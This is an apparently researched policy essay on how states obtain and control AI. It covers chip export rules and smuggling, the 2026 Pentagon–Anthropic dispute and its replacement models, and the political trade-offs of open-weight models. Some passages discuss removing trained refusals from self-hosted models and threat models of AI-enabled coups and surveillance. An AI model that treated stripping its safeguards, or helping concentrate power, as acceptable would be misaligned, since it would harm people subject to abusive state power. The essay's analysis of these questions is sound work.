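Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI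 Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

In late 2023, three weeks after the US blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore firm. Megaspeed ended that year with only $5.7 million in cash, according to McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

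Nobody has established how many chips reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question the hearings left open. The number matters much more for training a model than for running one. If a region legally imported 100,000 H100s and smugglers diverted one in a thousand, they would have 100. That is enough to hold five copies of Kimi K3, but DeepSeek used twenty times as many chips to train V3.

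### Rented chips and the November rule

Until recently a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS, the US export-control agency, had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from serving such customers. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

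An interim rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 narrows this route. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

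"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the size in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

That is a high threshold for a state that only wants to run a model. Sixteen H100s are about 2% of it, and by the earlier calculation, 1,000 agents running DeepSeek-R1 would fit on 97 chips. A company could stay just below the limit and train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about five months, though V3 is now two years old and the newest models need far more computing power to train. Other US rules on military customers may apply to smaller amounts, but to follow them a data centre would have to know who was really behind the account.

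The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and that the public can comment until 19 January. The firm calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals "contestable", so lawyers may argue for some time about whether those rentals were legal. McGuire expects Congress to pass further controls by the end of the year, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

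A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer as easily as one that hosts a model can, so rented chips are more useful for training a model that the customer then runs on its own hardware.

### States without a chip industry

China can fall back on Huawei's chips, but most states make no AI chips. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restores the requirement for other groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. A Malaysian ministry that wants eighteen H100s to run Kimi K3 now needs a licence that American officials may refuse.

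The rule makes an exception when the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States. The ministry could therefore use an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a separate licence for the chips, but the company could then cut off the ministry's access. The ministry could instead buy Huawei's Ascend chips, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using them could breach US export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The ministry would also be competing with Chinese companies for those chips.

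A small state often doesn't need advanced chips. A police force that wants to sort posts or draft reports can do much of that work with models that fit in a laptop's 32 gigabytes of memory, and export officials don't try to license every laptop. Several such laptops cost less than a patrol car. Export controls would limit the same force if it wanted to run hundreds of AI agents on its archives at once or train a national model from scratch.

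### Who can refuse a state its chips

Chip makers cannot easily withdraw a chip they have sold. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so an H100 on an isolated network keeps working even if Nvidia or the US government later decides the buyer should not have it. But chips fail over time. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded more than 200 faults in the chips or their memory, an annual rate of 8 or 9%. A state running Kimi K3 on eighteen chips might lose one or two a year and could keep a few spares. With 10,000 chips, it would need several hundred replacements a year, which a seller or government could withhold.

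Nvidia has shown little desire to refuse sales. It lobbied to sell more chips to China, and put Megaspeed on its no-sell list only after learning of a US investigation. The decisions that held back large numbers of chips came from officials in Washington and, for the 600,000 in Hong Kong, from officials in Beijing who wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42, which depended on American chips, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as part of a US-backed deal with Microsoft. The condition was meant to keep American technology away from China, so it would not have helped a developer that objected to how the Emirates police their residents.

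## What the Pentagon did when a developer refused

The US Department of Defense can buy almost any chip and hire almost any contractor, so it is better placed than most states to run its own models. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. It moved most of the work to closed models from Anthropic's competitors rather than to open-weight models. It also signed up two suppliers of open-weight models, though little military work with their models has become public.

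### Two limits Anthropic would not drop

Claude reached the military's classified networks in late 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run there. People used it inside Maven, a Palantir system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, to summarize large amounts of raw information.

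Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on the 26th. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, which could force other contractors to drop it too. Fortune (2026) called the step unprecedented. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (by 2 September).

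Anthropic sued over the blacklisting, which the Pentagon had based on two laws. In August a district judge called the Pentagon's actions under one law "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting under the other (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The removal continued throughout the litigation.

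Anthropic refused to drop two limits, and the Pentagon then chose to remove the model, which commanders kept using in the meantime. Because Anthropic did not cut off access, the case is good evidence of what a rich state does when it dislikes a developer's terms, but weaker evidence of what a state would do if it lost a model overnight, as customers of Fable 5 did that June.

### From Claude to ChatGPT and Grok

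Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who conceded in mid-February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly and that the other companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses. But OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, had also agreed to supply the classified cloud.

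OpenAI said its agreement also set limits, prohibiting mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A few days later, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add protections against surveillance, but they had not signed the new wording when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) appeared. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the agreement still allows anything the government considers legal. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks told Bloomberg that the company had turned down a compromise because it thought the Pentagon could set the restrictions aside at will.

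The agreement also left OpenAI with some run-time leverage. OpenAI said it would keep control of the safeguards, have its own security-cleared staff work alongside officials, and run its models only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" computers in the field. According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained in a lawsuit, OpenAI would also place engineers with military units, including combatant commands (The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026)). Hegseth had promised that the military would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Self-hosting an open-weight model would have served that aim better than a second hosted service.

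Reports in March said the Pentagon would build its own models, which could mean training one from scratch or adapting published weights. But in June the models the Pentagon was testing as replacements came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the results to reporters in September, he named ChatGPT and Grok.

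### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the morning's press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Oracle joined a few hours later. Some reports therefore count eight companies, while others, such as Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), count seven.

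At the time of the announcement, some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not report any models in use and gave no dates or prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish which companies already had permission to operate on the networks.

Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had learned not to depend on one partner, so it had signed up proprietary developers, infrastructure companies and suppliers of "open source, which is a new effort here at the department". The military had already run open-weight models on classified networks, in the Army's CamoGPT and Scale AI's version of Llama, so the new part was presumably a department-wide agreement with companies that publish weights.

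### What Nvidia and Reflection had to offer

At the end of June, Palantir launched its system for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models in government agencies. Edwards (2026) writes in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* that the system works in classified settings and can train the models further on records of an agency's own use, but names no agency that had installed it. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that Nvidia introduced Nemotron 4 in early December with the slogan "own your own intelligence".

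Reflection, a New York company founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released any model when it signed the agreement. It unveiled its first, Beam, five months later, on 5 October. That was too late to help replace Claude, which the Pentagon stopped using at about the same time. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that in the company's own tests Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Reflection then published Beam's weights and its recipes for the later stages of training, which should make Beam easier to adapt than most open-weight models (Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

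The table shows how far each supplier had got by early December 2026.

| Model | Weights | Publicly reported military use |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Closed | Unclassified work on GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Closed | Maven, and unclassified work on GenAI.mil since 31 August |
| xAI's Grok | Closed | Maven, and unclassified work on GenAI.mil since 31 August |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | Open | None confirmed, though contractors offer to install and adapt it |
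| Reflection's Beam | Open | None confirmed |
| A small model that Scale AI has not named | Open | Fine-tuned for intelligence writing |

The last row comes from Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). The company fine-tuned a small open model for a customer in the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It says the fine-tuned model writes intelligence reports better than systems built on frontier models, at less than 1% of the cost, and runs on portable hardware that officers can use when communications are down. Scale AI sells this service and gives no test scores. It also doesn't say whether officers have used the model in the field, or whether it was a Nemotron.

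OpenAI's February agreement covered only the cloud, so an officer without a connection could not have used ChatGPT under it. A small open-weight model can work offline, which makes it useful there even if the hosted model is better. The Army's August model, which EdgeRunner helped adapt from open weights, is another modest project of this kind. There may be larger classified uses that no one has reported.

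The two open-weight suppliers are also less independent than they look. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which has agreed to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing power, according to Forlini. Reflection's next model may therefore depend on chips rented from SpaceX, which sells the Pentagon a closed model.

### Why removing Claude took seven months

On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". However, 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, summarises a BBC report in which several sources said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. Nusca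 (2026), in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*, attributes the delay partly to Claude's deep integration in a Palantir platform, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had good reason to make the change look easy. Either way, the removal took about seven months from Hegseth's announcement and ended about a month late.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Adapting what people had built around Claude was harder. Maven contained prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's tools, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone. Prompts also have to be retested, because a prompt that gets a careful summary from one model may get a poor one from another.

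Any replacement also had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Users also had to learn what mistakes the new model made, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the replacement's.

Some units moved faster. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But deployment could be slow even with a willing supplier. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear on GenAI.mil in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security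 testing.

The Pentagon would have faced nearly all of these obstacles if it had switched to an open-weight model. It would still have needed to rewrite the prompts, pass the reviews and retrain the users. Having the weights protects a state against losing that model later, but it does little to speed up the move away from a model people already depend on.

### The request for fewer refusals

In September The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". The request concerned refusals trained into the models. For example, the public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

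OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with the company. Several details make the draft explanation less certain. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, retracted this within hours and later said it was not final. OpenAI and the Pentagon signed some version of the same amendment on 6 February. The contract update of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

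The documents show that the Pentagon wanted the change, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. Other closed developers had apparently been more flexible. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI at first offered the military the same ChatGPT it offered everyone else.

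With an open-weight model, the Pentagon's engineers or a contractor could have trained the refusals away without asking the developer. The Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI anyway, which suggests that it valued the closed model's abilities, or the company's support, more than complete control over refusals. Self-hosting also lets an agency add refusals. Scale AI trains Nemotron to refuse dangerous requests because an isolated network may have no separate filter to catch them. In its example, the model should summarize a chemical plant accident for an analyst but refuse to explain how to cause one.

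### Did open weights matter?

The simplest reading is that open weights hardly mattered, because Anthropic's competitors were willing to take its place. The dates support this. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply models for classified networks before March, the Pentagon announced its open-source effort in May, and Reflection had nothing to deliver until October.

The other reading is that open-weight models strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position even though it seldom used them. A supplier that knows its customer could leave will ask for less. In May, Michael spoke of having "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary", and in August an official told Vincent that the department was building a system to prevent "vendor lock".

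A calculation shows when each reading would hold. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude without limits at 100, a rival closed model at 95 and an open-weight model at 70. Anthropic's limits reduce Claude's value by 20, and having to switch reduces the value of either alternative by 10.

| Choice | Value if only Anthropic insists on limits | Value if every closed developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Claude and accept the limits | 80 | 80 |
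| Move to the rival closed model | 85 | 65 |
| Move to the open-weight model | 60 | 60 |

If only Anthropic insists on limits, the Pentagon moves to the rival, as it would even if no open-weight model existed. If every closed developer insists on the same limits, the Pentagon does best to keep Claude and accept them. It would choose the open-weight model only if the limits reduced Claude's value to it by more than 40. If the open-weight model's value rose from 70 to 85, that threshold would fall to 25.

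The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Open-weight models limit how much closed developers can demand when they all make the same demand, but matter little while one good competitor will accept the customer's terms. In 2026 the Pentagon had such competitors. Still, its bargaining position does not seem to have been especially strong in March, when it agreed to give OpenAI more protections against surveillance, although it may have given up little by agreeing.

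The US military is also an unusual customer. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and it is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network, so the option of using open-weight models is less useful to it than to many other states. But unlike most other states, it can count on several leading AI companies competing for its business.

Willing competitors can replace the model of a developer that refuses only if theirs is about as good. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, despite the ban. According to Martin, Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment". The government seems to have been stricter about Claude, which wrote summaries that other models could also write, than about a model that gave it an advantage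 over opponents.

The number of deployments can't show which of the two readings is right, because the Pentagon might rarely run open-weight models under either one. Records of the negotiations would be better evidence. If officials told OpenAI or Google that they would adapt Nemotron unless the company relaxed its terms, and the company then did so, open weights strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. The redacted part of OpenAI's February contract and the equivalent papers from Google and xAI, which The Intercept is still waiting for, might show whether terms changed after May.

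The next contracts could provide a further test. The prototype agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI date from July 2025, and OpenAI's runs for two years, so renewal talks are likely by mid-2027. By then the Pentagon will have had months to try Beam and Nemotron 4. If closed developers accept looser terms as American open-weight models improve, even though officials rarely run those models, that would favour the bargaining explanation. But competition among closed developers could also loosen terms, so the strongest evidence would come from a use that all of them refused. If the Pentagon used an open-weight model instead, that would show that open weights had mattered. If it gave up the use or accepted limits on it, the developers would have kept their leverage.

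## Whether developers should hold this leverage

Suppose that in 2027 every closed developer refuses to let the Pentagon use its AI for a particular purpose, and the Pentagon abandons that use. Some people would welcome this as a check on the military, while others would object that a few companies had overruled an elected government. The two sides disagree about who should be able to stop a state from using force, so better evidence about models, chips or staff wouldn't settle the argument.

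### When a state needs fewer people

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over institutions, describes two checks this places on a government. The government can't do too much harm to its soldiers and police or to the people they come from, and the soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, if AI did the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused.

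Automated censorship has a similar effect on a smaller scale. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, a small model cut the number of human reviewers from 10,000 to 209. If one reviewer in 1,000 would tell a journalist what the censors were looking for, at least one of the 10,000 would almost certainly do so. With 209 reviewers, the chance that any of them would is about 19%, and the state could choose them more carefully.

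A hosted model would replace just as many reviewers, but the company running it could still refuse, and the model might too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude's refusal to help with an illegitimate grab for power to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. A state that runs an open-weight model can train such refusals away.

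This seems to count against open weights, but Davidson's own view is more mixed. In a January 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson worried about one faction having much better AI than its opponents. A government could bring that about by restricting everyone else's access in the name of safety. Davidson thought AI safety researchers had been too keen on restrictions, and favoured releasing models by default when there was no risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

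Davidson would still not publish the weights of superhuman AI, because two or three competing projects could already check one another. For the most sensitive abilities, Davidson suggested giving access to groups that balance each other, such as 100 members of each party in Congress, along with officials and judges.

That plan assumes a country with rival parties and independent judges. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the danger will appear first in countries that use leading models but don't make them, because the guardrails that protect people in the producing countries don't cover people elsewhere. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports this, because the surveillance limit the company defended covered only Americans.

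### Whether a company's refusal is accountable

A company is a poor substitute for thousands of soldiers who can each refuse an order, because its executives decide for all its customers at once, usually about a whole category of use. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* quotes Anthropic as saying it could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand. A conscientious objector might say the same, but no single objector controls a system the military already depends on.

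In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that an institution controlling access to a technology can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a government that misuses AI, and people under surveillance can't appeal a developer's decision to serve the police who are watching them.

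Defenders of refusal can reply that turning down work is different from governing. A doctor doesn't need to be elected to refuse to take part in executions. This reply is convincing as long as the state can find another supplier, and the Pentagon had a willing replacement for Anthropic within hours. A refusal this easy to get around does little harm to democracy, but it also does little to restrain the military. If nobody could have replaced Anthropic, its refusal could have stopped an abusive programme, or a lawful one that most voters wanted.

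Developers' record also offers too little evidence that they would refuse the right customers. Microsoft restricted Unit 8200's use of its cloud only after journalists reported on the surveillance. OpenAI's ban on the accounts behind the Qianyue monitoring tool did not stop the group from using Llama, but it did let OpenAI tell the public about the tool. Such exposure may be the better argument for hosting, because it lets courts, legislators and journalists respond without leaving the final decision to the company.

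### What open weights do for activists

A company that hosts a model can see dissidents' activity as well as censors'. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, bases much of his argument on this in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company, and a government can demand it or a spy can steal it. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. An open-weight model on the activist's own laptop avoids both problems.

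The foundation has equipped dozens of activists with AI assistants, including Venezuela's Leopoldo López and Afghanistan's Roya Mahboob. Gladstein has seen activists use AI to create apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone can't run such assistants and that local AI is still at an early stage. Some of this work therefore probably relied on models running on other people's servers, so it is better evidence that AI helps activists than that self-hosting does.

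Gladstein also writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023. People there can get many of the same models from Chinese sites, but those sites may record who downloads what.

Writing in private does not protect an activist who then has to publish. Webster thinks the Chinese state could probably trace any attempt to reach people at scale, whether or not AI had helped. He adds that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the government even without AI. His argument is about mass mobilisation in a closely watched country. An activist who only wants to translate a leaked document or sort witness statements could gain a good deal from a private model.

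Police can use the same models, and they have case files, identity registers, servers and paid staff. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to compare what a release gives each side. Suppose a group would otherwise get an equally good model at a random time, at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, releasing it adds, on average,

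*q* × e^(−*λt*)

Commey focuses mainly on hackers and the people who defend software against them. In the baseline, well-resourced adversaries have a rate of 0.95 per year, so they wait just over a year on average, while scattered defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. After one year, a release adds 0.39*q* for the adversaries and 0.50*q* for the defenders, because more of the defenders would still have been waiting without it.

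If police and activists had the same rates, a release would help activists more only if the model were worth at least 78% as much to them as to the police. An activist working alone on a laptop would struggle to get that much value from it. But if the police already had a model good enough for their work, the release would not help them with that work, and activists would still gain. The case for publishing is therefore stronger when police only want to sort posts than when they want to trace hidden networks. Commey's rates are illustrative rather than measured, so the 78% figure shows how the comparison works but does not establish who would benefit more.

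### Whether Chinese weights make a country independent

Supporters of national control over AI argue that no country should rely on a system that a foreign company or government can switch off, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents open weights as a way for poorer countries to build AI they control, and argues that restricting access would deepen existing inequalities. A hospital in Kenya, for example, has good reason to want a model that the US government can't withdraw. But a government's independence doesn't always benefit its people, because foreign companies also lose the ability to cut off its secret police.

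Self-hosted Chinese models can still tie a country to Chinese suppliers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI in 2025, using DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure, so its independence from Washington was limited too. Huawei has also opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model with it, and pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan.

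Sharma thinks the dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter can leave. The dependence could deepen as more engineers, software and adapted models come to rely on one Chinese model family. Switching can then be expensive. When the United States began removing Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later.

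Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have used a mix of American and Chinese base models to avoid relying on either country. If one supplier stops publishing models or attaches conditions, they can use another's. They still depend on the two countries together, but few countries could afford to be independent of both.

### The industry letter

Nvidia and more than 230 other companies and organisations made a commercial version of this argument in their open letter of 24 July 2026. They want customers to keep their own data, adapt their models and avoid being locked into one provider. They also argue that a few closed models create single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but reject a ban.

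Many signatories sell the chips, servers or services that customers need to run open-weight models. Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face, according to Journal of Democracy. Konwinski's two companies also signed. Google and OpenAI joined later, which left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

OpenAI sells closed models and also publishes smaller ones, so its position is less contradictory than it looks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on an isolated network with "no usage policy to negotiate". The limits OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon in February 2026 therefore apply to its hosted models but not to the gpt-oss models, which it had published six months earlier.

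Anthropic has an interest in hosted access, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not asked for a ban on open weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes Amodei as saying that a US ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies but achieve little, because bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei disputes the letter's claim about defenders. Anthropic warns that a capable model might soon help someone weaponise a virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

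Both sides argue mainly about hackers, pathogens and competition. The letter does not discuss what police could do with open-weight models, although its argument for customer control applies to a police force as much as to a hospital.

### Four proposals

The main proposals are to keep the most capable models closed, release them in stages, publish them freely while controlling chips, or limit what states may do with AI. Only the last would directly restrict a state that already has a model capable enough for its purposes.

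| Proposal | State with a sufficient model | State that needs a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most capable models closed | Carries on | Has to ask a host, unless another developer publishes |
| Release models in stages | Carries on | Waits for the public release |
| Publish freely and control chips | Carries on, but may struggle to expand | Gets the weights but may lack the hardware |
| Limit state use by law | Has to stop banned uses if someone enforces the law | Faces the same limits with any model |

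Özcan and colleagues combine the first two proposals. They would base how openly a model is released on its tested risk, and let only verified researchers download the riskiest models, much as medical databases vet their users. They accept that some models might never be safe to publish, which would leave most of the world without them. At present each developer decides for itself. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it to misbehave before concluding that it was safe enough to publish, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

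Even a shared standard would probably miss surveillance, because a test for dangerous abilities would not flag a model's ability to sort messages by topic. Enforcement would also be hard. Sharma doubts that a US ban on downloading models would be lawful, and notes that Congress has so far restricted only the government's own purchases and systems.

Staged release works best when defenders can use the delay. Commey counts a head start as successful only if chosen defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year and the delay lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

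*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With *λ* at 0.95 and defenders who take three months on average, a two-week delay like the one for GLM-5.3 succeeds about 14% of the time, and a three-month delay about 57%. If the adversary already has a good enough model, the chance of success is zero. Staged release also works better against hacking than against surveillance, because a company can fix a flaw in its software before the release, but people whose messages the police are reading have no equivalent fix.

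Chip controls would let activists and small countries keep using modest models while making it harder for authoritarian states to train new models or run thousands of agents. They would do little to stop a police force from using a model that fits on a laptop. Some researchers would also build controls into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this promising if several countries share and audit the system, but warns that a government could use it to deny computing power for political reasons. An off-switch in the hardware would restore leverage over self-hosted models while they run, and whoever controlled it would raise the same accountability questions that developers do now.

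Legal limits apply whichever model a state uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, though the Act doesn't cover military or national security uses. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features enabling authoritarianism, such as merging large databases and leaving gaps in oversight, don't necessarily depend on advanced or accurate AI. This is a good reason to regulate how AI is used. A law that stops police from joining health records to location data would help even if every model were public.

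The same study lists "symbolic safeguards" among the characteristics of authoritarianism, and a government that controls its courts can ignore its own laws. Pressure from other countries might help with weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their military systems, because human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. A treaty requiring this would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need access to a military's closed network to learn whether an officer reviews each target or just approves what the model proposes.
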